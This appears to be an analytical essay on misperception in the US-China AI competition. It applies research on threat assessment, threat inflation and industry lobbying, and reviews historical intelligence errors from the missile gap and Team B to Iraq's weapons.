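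One belief of this kind is that "China will never slow down their AI development". A host on *Chinese AI*, from the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, says many AI policy discussions at a conference in Berkeley started from that assumption, including some with technical staff from leading labs. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the similar claim that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS". Neither statement is evidence of what China would do. "Never" is also hard to test, because someone who believes it can treat any Chinese pause as temporary or forced. A forecast that Beijing has a 20% chance of slowing down within a year of an American slowdown would at least give people something to check.

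Jervis also distrusts sets of unrelated beliefs that all support the same policy. In the American debate over a nuclear test ban, supporters tended to think both that fallout was very harmful and that a ban would make peace more likely, while opponents tended to reject both claims. Yet the harm from fallout has little to do with whether a treaty prevents war. In AI, someone who wants to slow development may also believe that China is far behind, that Beijing would slow down too and that regulation costs little. These are separate questions, so someone whose answers all favour slowing down has reason to check whether that preference influenced them.

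### Imagining a rival with one mind

Jervis argues that people tend to see another government as more centralized and deliberate than it is. They know about the quarrels and muddled instructions within their own government, but they see only what the other government ends up doing. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle their dispute over the islands. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's actions were official policy.

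The common claim that China's mass surveillance and control of the internet give its AI labs a data advantage makes the same mistake. Qian replies that Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Rednote are closed to outside crawlers (programs that collect web pages), and that Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so labs in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet data. China would have a national data advantage only if the state made competing companies pool their data and the pooled data helped.

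Training on raw data also takes a smaller share of computing power than it used to. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, took 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and should take 7% by late 2026. The share for post-training, which uses more specialized data to improve particular skills, should rise from 5% to 55%. These figures measure only the use of computing power, so they don't prove that raw text has lost its value, but they suggest that a large store of surveillance records is less useful than people often assume.

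Jervis noticed a related bias in how people explain a rival's behaviour. They tend to credit their own policy when the rival does what they want, and to blame the rival's character when it does something harmful. An American official might credit chip controls when a Chinese lab delays a model, but blame Beijing's ambition when China spends more on its own chips, even though the controls could have caused both.

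Governments also tend to assume that others can see their peaceful aims. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which sounds more like a commercial goal than a plan for conquest. Chinese readers had less reason to take it that way. Transformer reports that the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and that a Chinese participant there said its first line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how a slogan meant for voters and customers can sound to a rival.

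All these habits make a rival look more threatening, and Jervis thinks that decision-makers generally see other states as more hostile than they are. In his reading of history, he found more false alarms than cases of misplaced trust. That comparison is not fully reliable, because a real threat can look like a false alarm if a government's preparations prevented the attack. Jervis adds that a government might sensibly leave its bias towards seeing hostility uncorrected if it expects misplaced trust to do more harm than an unnecessary arms race.

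### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks the way we do. Jervis quotes the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who thought Chamberlain's narrow background as a businessman and city politician left him unable to believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself. Trevor-Roper wrote, "If Chamberlain wanted peace, so must Hitler." Jervis also reports the objection that many prominent British figures of the 1930s held views one would not predict from their backgrounds.

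Mirror-imaging misled Chamberlain into trusting Hitler, but it can also cause alarm. Americans who expect AGI to bring lasting dominance may assume that Beijing expects the same. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive plan for using AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, does say it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people. An American who reads "AGI" in a translation could therefore see an ambition that the Chinese writer didn't intend.

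Some people in China do think like Californian engineers. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, have all said that they want to build AGI. But they have fewer resources. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require. The absence of that effort is better evidence of the government's intent than the wording of a plan.

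### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Organizations make mistakes of their own. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) compares how political leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term aims. Yarhi-Milo read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases differ in how the adversary's forces and behaviour changed.

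| Who was judging | The adversary's forces | The adversary's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Carter's administration, on the Soviet Union | Grew moderately | Signed an arms treaty in 1979, then invaded Afghanistan |
| Reagan's second administration, on the Soviet Union | Shrank moderately | Mikhail Gorbachev made very costly concessions |
| British government, on Nazi Germany | Grew at an unprecedented rate from a weak start | Became steadily more aggressive |

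Yarhi-Milo tested three theories of how observers judge an adversary's intent, which make different predictions about an arms treaty. In the first, observers judge by costly behaviour, so their views should change when the adversary signs the treaty. In the second, they judge by military strength, so the change should come when the adversary scraps the missiles. Her own theory, selective attention, predicts that leaders and agencies will look at different things. A leader may ignore both the signature and the scrapping and be swayed by a conversation with the other side's leader.

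She checked whether people's opinions changed when each theory predicted they would, and whether the reasons they gave at the time matched the theory. The evidence strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two theories. The mixed support is striking because she had included an easy test for each of them. Gorbachev's concessions should have favoured the theory about costly behaviour, and Germany's rearmament should have favoured the one about military strength.

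Leaders gave great weight to vivid evidence, meaning information that is concrete, personal and emotionally involving. Meetings with an adversary are the best example. Chamberlain came home from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. A table of German aircraft production could not have influenced him as much, even if it was more reliable. She told Debenedetti (2016), in *Q&A*, that leaders are "affected by their own intuition", sometimes more than by intelligence reports.

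Intelligence agencies rely more on an adversary's weapons than on other evidence when they judge what it wants. They have no straightforward way to find out its intentions, and they spend most of their resources studying its weapons, which they can track from year to year and present in figures.

The result for agencies is less certain than the one for leaders. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that American intelligence reports in the Carter years fit both her theory and the theory about military strength. An agency might count missiles out of habit, or because missiles are the best evidence it has. In the British case, she relied mainly on reports by the Chiefs of Staff, which combined the work of the three armed services' intelligence branches. Military intelligence officers would be expected to write mostly about military forces.

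All three cases also involve Western democracies judging non-democracies, because the archives of non-democracies reveal too little. The study is therefore a poor guide to how Chinese leaders judge Washington. Yarhi-Milo also did not ask who was right. Chamberlain's meetings misled him, but Reagan came to trust Gorbachev partly through meetings, and most historians think he was right to. Since vivid evidence can be reliable, the study doesn't show that leaders should always defer to their intelligence agencies.

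Nobody has done a comparable study of AI, but it is fairly clear what the main assessors count. CAISI and AISI run benchmarks, so a week after a Chinese model's release they can report a great deal about its capability, but almost nothing about how many Chinese factories or army units use it. Officials who enforce export controls count chips and companies under suspicion. A lab's security team looks for suspicious accounts, so it sees the Chinese users who are hackers or are copying its models, and has little reason to study the rest.

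Such work may also change what people notice. Jervis describes an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. The training had not necessarily made them wrong, since people who expect violence also spot it sooner when it is there. A lab's investigators may likewise be quicker both to recognize a real Chinese spying operation and to see one where none exists.

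American leaders get their vivid evidence about AI mostly from product launches. A Chinese model at the top of a public ranking is easy to grasp and to post about, as the reaction to Kimi K3 showed. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which uses item response theory and has a margin of error, is much less vivid. If Yarhi-Milo is right, a better statistical method will do little to change a president's mind, but one frank conversation with Xi Jinping about losing control of AI might change it a lot, whether or not Xi was sincere.

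### When companies and the state are hard to tell apart

A government's trade rules can also turn uncertainty about a rival into a harsh policy. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) asks how easily one state can distinguish another's military use of a technology from its civilian use, which he calls "distinguishability". He argues that this depends on how firmly the other state controls private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together, as well as on the technology itself, which earlier scholars had mostly focused on. The same chip is therefore easier to sell to a country where companies can refuse to work with the army.

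Since the 1990s, Washington's policy had been to approve exports of dual-use goods to Chinese civilian buyers and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. This required officials to know which buyers were civilian. Under Xi, China has brought companies, universities and the armed forces closer together in the name of national security, and Kot argues that American officials increasingly found it impossible to tell civilian buyers from military ones. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country.

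This can happen even if the rival has become no more hostile. Suppose 100 Chinese firms each want to buy a shipment of chips, and five of them will pass theirs on to the army. Each sale is worth 1 unit to the seller's country, but each shipment that reaches the army does that country 30 units of harm. If officials can identify the five, they refuse them and gain 95 units from the rest. If they can't, selling to everyone would bring 100 units of benefit and 150 of harm, so they do better by refusing everyone, even though the number of military buyers is the same.

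The 95 civilian firms will probably see the ban as an attack on China's economy, even if American officials mean it as a security measure. A semiconductor expert whom Kot quotes said that five years earlier he would have called such rules "an act of war". The misjudgement comes later, if American officials start to assume that a firm serves the army just because they can't tell whether it does, or if Beijing takes the breadth of the ban as proof that Washington never cared about the army.

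Chinese analysts face the same difficulty when they look at American companies. Transformer reports that Palantir has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI won one for $249 million in 2022. Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's senior technology officials, used to be a managing director at Scale AI. American firms have far more freedom than Chinese ones to refuse their government, but an analyst in Beijing who looked only at contracts and officials' past jobs could easily miss the difference.

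Kot cautions that he studied only one country's policy towards one rival, and he worries that the contrast between a free American economy and a state-run Chinese one is too simple. The cause could also run the other way. Officials who already see China as a threat are more likely to suspect its companies, so suspicion would come before the blurred lines between those companies and the state. Kot suggests that later research could separate the two explanations by comparing countries that seem equally threatening.

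### Who gains from the race account

Threat inflation means describing a threat as larger than the evidence supports. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* lists bad historical analogies, misread signals and financial or political interests among the causes of threat inflation. The institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, adds that leaders can inflate a threat even when their agencies have described it fairly accurately.

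Technology firms have promoted the idea of a race with China, according to an investigation by Transformer. The journalist based much of it on a paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

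Firms have also used the argument for very different purposes.

| Year | Who | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, after a scandal over Facebook users' data | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | A campaign website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for | Defeat of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests |
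| 2025 | OpenAI, in comments to the White House | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | Fewer state laws on AI |

OpenAI's comments mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes their warning about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri calls the wider argument, that a country must give up safety rules to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice". A ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which reflected this argument, passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 but was not enacted.

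The political scientist Jack Snyder offered a theory of such campaigns in *Myths of Empire* (1991), where he asked why great powers so often expand until they harm themselves. He argued that a few groups, such as arms makers and navies, gain a lot from an aggressive policy, while the burden is spread thinly over everyone else. Those groups therefore have more reason to campaign, and they often know more about the supposed threat than their opponents do. They also back one another's policies. In Germany before 1914, industrialists and the navy got a battle fleet, and landowners got tariffs on grain. The fleet antagonized Britain and the tariffs antagonized Russia, so Germany ended up with more enemies than any one group had wanted. Snyder thought that leaders may, over time, come to believe the stories that they or their predecessors told to win support.

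Parts of this theory fit AI well. A Pentagon contractor gains directly from alarm about China, while any harm from weaker safety rules is spread across the public. A lab that wants new power stations and an investor who wants fewer state laws can support the same slogan. Snyder also noticed that such campaigns tend to describe the enemy as both a deadly danger and easy to beat. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both claims can be true, but together they make it hard to imagine evidence that would justify a change of policy.

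The theory fits less well elsewhere, because the industry doesn't agree on what it wants. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed stricter controls. These firms gain from selling to China or to companies that do, so they have a reason to play down the danger of sales. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. A firm's interests seem to affect which threat it talks about and which remedy it prefers more than whether it exaggerates.

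The evidence that firms made the argument is also stronger than the evidence that it changed policy. President Biden's officials imposed the 2022 chip controls even though the controls cost American chip makers sales. Several of those officials had come from research groups that worried about advanced AI. Transformer acknowledges that some supporters of the race account are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two research organizations that the article says helped shape Biden's policy.

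An interested party can be right, but its warning is weak evidence because it would probably have given the warning even if the threat weren't serious. Suppose a contractor would warn about China with a probability of 0.95 if the threat were serious and 0.85 if it weren't. Its warning should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious threat from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose a chip seller that loses money by warning would do so with a probability of 0.4 if the threat were serious and 0.1 if it weren't. Its warning should raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to 80%. Officials who want to learn from industry should therefore listen most closely when a company makes an argument that could reduce its own sales.

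Rivals can also have reasons to exaggerate their progress. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* reports a warning by the AI expert Missy Cummings that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. Other countries may then spend heavily to copy something that doesn't exist. Faking is harder when a model's weights are published, because anyone can test the model, but outsiders can't test a secret military system.

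### Testing the claims that China is winning

Qian examines six reasons people give for thinking that China is catching up or winning. Three concern inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data) and three concern results (commercial success, use of open-weight models and spread through the economy). Many people who accept that Chinese models are behind still use these claims to argue that slowing down is too risky for America. Qian thinks they often mistake a plan for an achievement, or a few examples for the whole picture, and that they keep looking for such evidence because they fear losing.

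Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. That is a loss of about 2.3% a year, and some of the other 13 may not have gone to China. People who make the claim about talent usually start with examples such as Yang Zhilin, who returned from the United States and now runs Moonshot. Qian also reports that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs do, and that researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025.

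These figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but weaker evidence about the next few years, because they leave out researchers who trained in China and never left. An average can also miss the most important individuals, such as the returnee who founded the company that built Kimi K3. Qian points out that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That could mean Chinese labs are short of people, or that a small team can get quite close to the frontier. The 35.7% figure also shows how much the United States would lose if it drove those researchers away.

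China has a real advantage in electricity because it generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian objects that China has less electricity per person and that Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of the supply. Neither objection is very strong, because the power a data centre needs doesn't depend on the country's population, and a government could move power from factories to computers.

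A better test is to compare each country's total electricity generation with what AI needs. A very large data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours. Twenty of them would use less than 2% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours that China generates a year, and about 4% of the roughly 4,400 that the United States generates. Both countries generate enough in total, though an American developer may wait years for a grid connection.

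Qian's stronger objection is that China is short of chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has enough advanced chips for 20 units of computing and enough spare power for 200, while the United States has chips for 100 and power for 120. Chips limit both countries, so China can do 20 units of computing and the United States 100, and doubling China's power would change nothing. But if China obtained chips for 150 units, it could use them all and overtake the United States, which could not go beyond 120 without more power. Electricity therefore gives China little help now but could help it a great deal if the chip shortage ended. People who cite China's power stations as proof that it is winning are treating a possible future advantage as a present one.

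Qian judges these claims by whether they would let China overtake America during a slowdown, and by that standard talent and electricity matter little. A general would use a different standard, and the claim about adoption could then matter more than the lag between models. Qian's explanation, anxiety, also applies to both sides. People who fear Beijing have reason to suspect that China is close, and people who fear losing control of AI have just as much reason to hope that it is far behind.

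## Past misjudgements of rival technology

Long before anyone worried about Chinese AI, American officials feared that rivals were ahead in technology. Historians can now check many of those fears against declassified estimates, official inquiries and the rivals' own records. In most of the seven cases below, a government overestimated the threat. In one, Western governments badly underestimated one of the largest secret weapons programmes of the century.

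### The feared German atomic bomb

The physicists who urged President Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. Their evidence was mainly about Germany's ability to do so. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed in Germany. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. In 1940 Germany captured the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some types of nuclear reactor use.

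In June 1942, however, Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. His armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The American Manhattan Project grew rapidly from that year and used 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944.

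The Alsos mission corrected the overestimate of Germany's atomic bomb programme. This team of American soldiers and scientists followed the Allied armies through Europe in search of German laboratories. In Strasbourg in late 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. In April 1945 the team found the last German experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch. British intelligence had concluded early in 1944 that Germany was probably doing no large-scale work on a bomb, but the Americans wanted proof.

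The Bulletin argues that the scientists were right to start the project with the little they knew, but that better intelligence in 1942 could have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons. Getting that intelligence would have required a source close to Speer, and even then Hitler could have changed his mind. The evidence from Strasbourg didn't stop the project. Germany surrendered about ten weeks before the first American test, but the United States could still use the bomb against Japan.

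### The bomber gap and the missile gap

From 1955 to 1957 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff blames the error on a lack of information about Soviet aircraft production and mistaken assumptions about what Soviet planners would think they needed. In 1954 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tanker aircraft by 1959, although its air force had no experience of refuelling in flight.

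The Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that it used as tankers. By 1958, U-2 spy plane photographs of aircraft factories and the CIA's detailed analysis of production had ended belief in the "bomber gap".

By then Americans were worried about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States in about half an hour. Before 1957 the agencies had expected the first working Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to right. The Soviet Union then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. The agencies moved their estimate up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast a rapid build-up, in what Garthoff calls a somewhat panicked reaction.

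| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | 100 by mid-1959, up to 500 by mid-1961 | Four in 1961 |
| All agencies, August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | Levelled off at 209 launchers in 1963–65 |
| All agencies, June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | Levelled off at 209 launchers in 1963–65 |
| Air Force Intelligence, June 1961 | Up to 1,450 by mid-1966 | Not reached until 1971 |

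When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, US intelligence agencies drew opposite conclusions. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had unsolved problems, while Air Force Intelligence thought it worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. In fact, Soviet leaders had decided to build only a handful of their bulky first missile and wait for a better one.

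The CIA (1975) later described the cause as an "information gap of major proportions", and said that spies, intercepted messages and photographs closed it in late 1961. In early September of that year, the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, with individual estimates ranging from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. The Office's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records that they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 later that month.

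The low end of the September estimate assumed a few launchers at the test site and one other base. The high end allowed for several working bases that nobody had found, because the agencies had good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. Of the five confirmed or possible bases, two were in places that analysts had never suspected, and many places they had suspected were empty. Air Force Intelligence still disagreed and put the number of launchers at about 50.

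The corrected 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet ICBMs was still too high, as the true number was four. The Bulletin, following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, writes that the estimate itself counted "exactly four" missiles, but the declassified text gives the higher range. The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, so it was well ahead on either figure.

The error mattered because American forces looked vulnerable. The Office of the Historian's earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* described three possible Soviet programmes. Under the fastest, the Soviet Union could be confident by about mid-1961 that its first salvo would severely damage most American bomber bases.

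The agencies overestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach America but underestimated the number aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union would need about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. They also expected about 700 medium bombers, less than half the number it had by 1960. Garthoff thinks the main cause was mirror-imaging, not a lack of information. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross the ocean and called the others "peripheral", but Soviet planners faced American bases and their nuclear weapons near Soviet borders.

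Garthoff also describes a general bias towards the worst plausible case. Analysts thought that underestimating the threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to unnecessary defence spending. That reasoning leaves out the rival's reaction. Garthoff says the estimates almost always treated Soviet plans as fixed, even though American policy could influence them.

### Team B

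In 1976 the CIA allowed outsiders to challenge its judgement of what the Soviet Union wanted. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the yearly intelligence estimates understated the Soviet threat. George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, agreed to an experiment in which three "B Teams" would study the same secret data as the government's analysts. Two examined technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet aims and became known as Team B.

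The third team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), didn't represent the agency's own view. It describes the team's task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates said. It also says the organizers deliberately chose people known for a more sombre view. The team had at most twelve weeks.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking worldwide dominance and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It cited Soviet military writings, a large civil defence programme, more than 700 facilities hardened against nuclear attack and the growth of many kinds of weapon at once. It accused the US government's analysts of relying too much on satellites and other technical sources, and of assuming that Soviet leaders shared the American belief that nobody could win a nuclear war.

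The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find American missile submarines, but nobody had seen a working new system. Team B found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. If an analyst assumes the worst and treats the absence of an expected system as a sign of concealment, no observation can count against the belief that it exists. Team B also made the narrower and sounder point that the chance of a Soviet success within ten years was above zero.

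The Backfire bomber provides the best numerical test of Team B's forecasts. The team expected "perhaps 500" by early 1984. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, the Soviet Union had built 235 by then and reached just under 500 only when production ended in 1993, nearly a decade later.

The agencies also disagreed about how far the Soviet Backfire bomber could fly, which determined whether it could threaten America. The Air Force estimated 5,400 nautical miles, and the CIA and the State Department estimated 3,525 to 4,150. The real figure was 3,700. Team B made no range estimate, and argued that refuelling in flight made the question less important. It acknowledged that the Soviets had few tankers and were basing the aircraft for use against Europe and China, but thought the bomber was meant for use against America as well.

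Team B's judgement of Soviet aims is harder to assess. In the early 1990s a Pentagon contractor interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war deterred Soviet leaders. Former officials have reasons to make themselves look peaceful, but the Soviet Union never tried to use the advantage that Team B expected it to have in the early 1980s, which is consistent with their accounts.

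The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) found that the choice of members had made the outcome on Soviet aims "predetermined", though the two technical teams had been useful. It criticized the procedure without trying to decide who was right. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He pointed out that earlier estimates had wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not go far beyond it.

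Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members, arguing that it would have made sense to pick people who had doubted the missile gap for a similar experiment after it. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. Moynihan's argument works only if someone then compares both sides' cases fairly. According to the committee, the government sent relatively junior analysts to debate well-known public figures, and leaks gave newspapers a one-sided account.

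People still disagree about the Team B exercise. The CIA's draft memorandum *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) asked whether Team B's report should be revered, discarded or treated as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that mirror-imaging and the other faults Team B identified still affect American assessments.

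Pipes (1986), in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, recalls an American official saying that anyone in his position who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Pipes took the remark as a sign that American thinking had moved away from mutual destruction. Team B had inferred from Soviet plans to win a nuclear war that Moscow wanted one. The remark weakens that inference, because if an American can plan to win a nuclear war without wanting to start one, such plans are poor evidence of Soviet intent.

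### Soviet biological weapons

Western governments made the opposite mistake about germ weapons: for years they underestimated the scale and quality of the Soviet programme, though they had suspicions about it. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty that banned these weapons. American officials had given up their own programme in 1969, partly because they doubted its military value, and they did not expect Moscow to start a much larger one.

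One strong clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The American government suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Satellites were of limited use because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

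The Soviet Union had expanded its programme after signing the treaty. The work covered anthrax, plague and smallpox, and much of it took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected to Britain in 1989, and later from Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, who moved to the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later, American and Russian scientists showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

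Analysts were wrong about both capability and intent, since they did not expect such extensive cheating. They could have given more weight to Sverdlovsk, but however well they reasoned, they probably could not have learned the programme's size without someone from inside it.

### RYaN and Able Archer

In the early 1980s the Soviet government misread the United States. In May 1981 Soviet leaders told senior officers of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence agency, that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB began an operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", to look for early signs of it. Officers abroad received lists of things to watch, such as lights left on late in government buildings and unusual drives for blood donations.

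The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. An American inquiry quoted by Business Insider found that the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements and that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on it. So many inputs may have made its results look objective, but people who already expected an attack had chosen the elements and their weights.

Officers who look only for signs of danger will nearly always find some. If they watch 300 signs, and each has a 5% chance of appearing in an ordinary week, about 15 will appear on average even if nobody is planning anything. Only a number well above 15 would suggest a plan. The KGB's staff had another reason to report too much. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them.

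Soviet leaders also had real events to worry about in 1983. The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure* lists the arrival in Europe of American Pershing II missiles that could reach Moscow in five to six minutes, President Reagan's plan for a missile defence system and his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". In November, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise procedures for using nuclear weapons, and Moscow thought it might be cover for a real attack.

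NATO had no such plan. During the exercise, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots of the US Air Force advised against responding to the unusual activity of Soviet-bloc forces. The danger passed when the exercise ended on 11 November. Reagan later called the Soviets "paranoid about being attacked" and wrote that his government ought to tell them that nobody intended to attack them.

American analysts made their own mistake by underestimating Soviet fear. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had earlier proposed Team B, concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015). Another document from the National Security Archive shows that the board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were "genuinely worried".

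Some historians doubt that war was close. American reports from 1983 and 1984, described in an official note published by the National Security Archive, differed in their conclusions, and some found that Moscow's propaganda exaggerated its fear. The KGB and some commanders may have been frightened while political leaders were less so. Either way, American analysts could have learned from asking how the exercise would look to a government that already expected an attack.

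### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The Fifth Generation project is the only one of the seven cases that concerns AI. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could dominate the computer industry. Many Americans found this easy to believe because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in cars and memory chips.

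Japan's intent was public, and nobody misread it. The error was to treat an ambitious plan from a successful country as a forecast of what it would achieve. Japan spent roughly $400 million and built working parallel computers, but the project ended in 1992 far short of its most ambitious goals. It had relied on a style of programming based on formal logic, and ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few people wanted its specialized machines.

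In response to the Japanese project, American computer companies set up a joint research group under Bobby Ray Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency, and Congress relaxed antitrust rules for such groups in 1984. The Pentagon's research agency spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, whose supporters cited the Japanese project to argue for funding. The programme also missed many of its goals, though some of its work on chips and parallel computing proved useful.

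Analysts could have corrected the error without spies, because Japanese researchers published their results and welcomed foreign visitors. An analyst in 1983 could have asked how many of the plan's goals anyone knew how to reach. Japan's success with cars and memory chips was evidence that it could manufacture known products well, but gave little indication of whether it could solve research problems that no one else had solved.

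### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 an American National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It also judged that Iraq had probably stocked between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents and could have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade.

The evidence was weak in several places. The CIA thought that high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for machines that enrich uranium, but experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from a false story told by "Curveball", an Iraqi in Germany whom American intelligence officers had not questioned themselves. Analysts also took Iraq's failure to account for old stocks as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

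The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions. The group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had kept others unsure about his weapons partly to deter Iran. The estimate was therefore much more wrong about Iraq's weapons than about Saddam's intentions.

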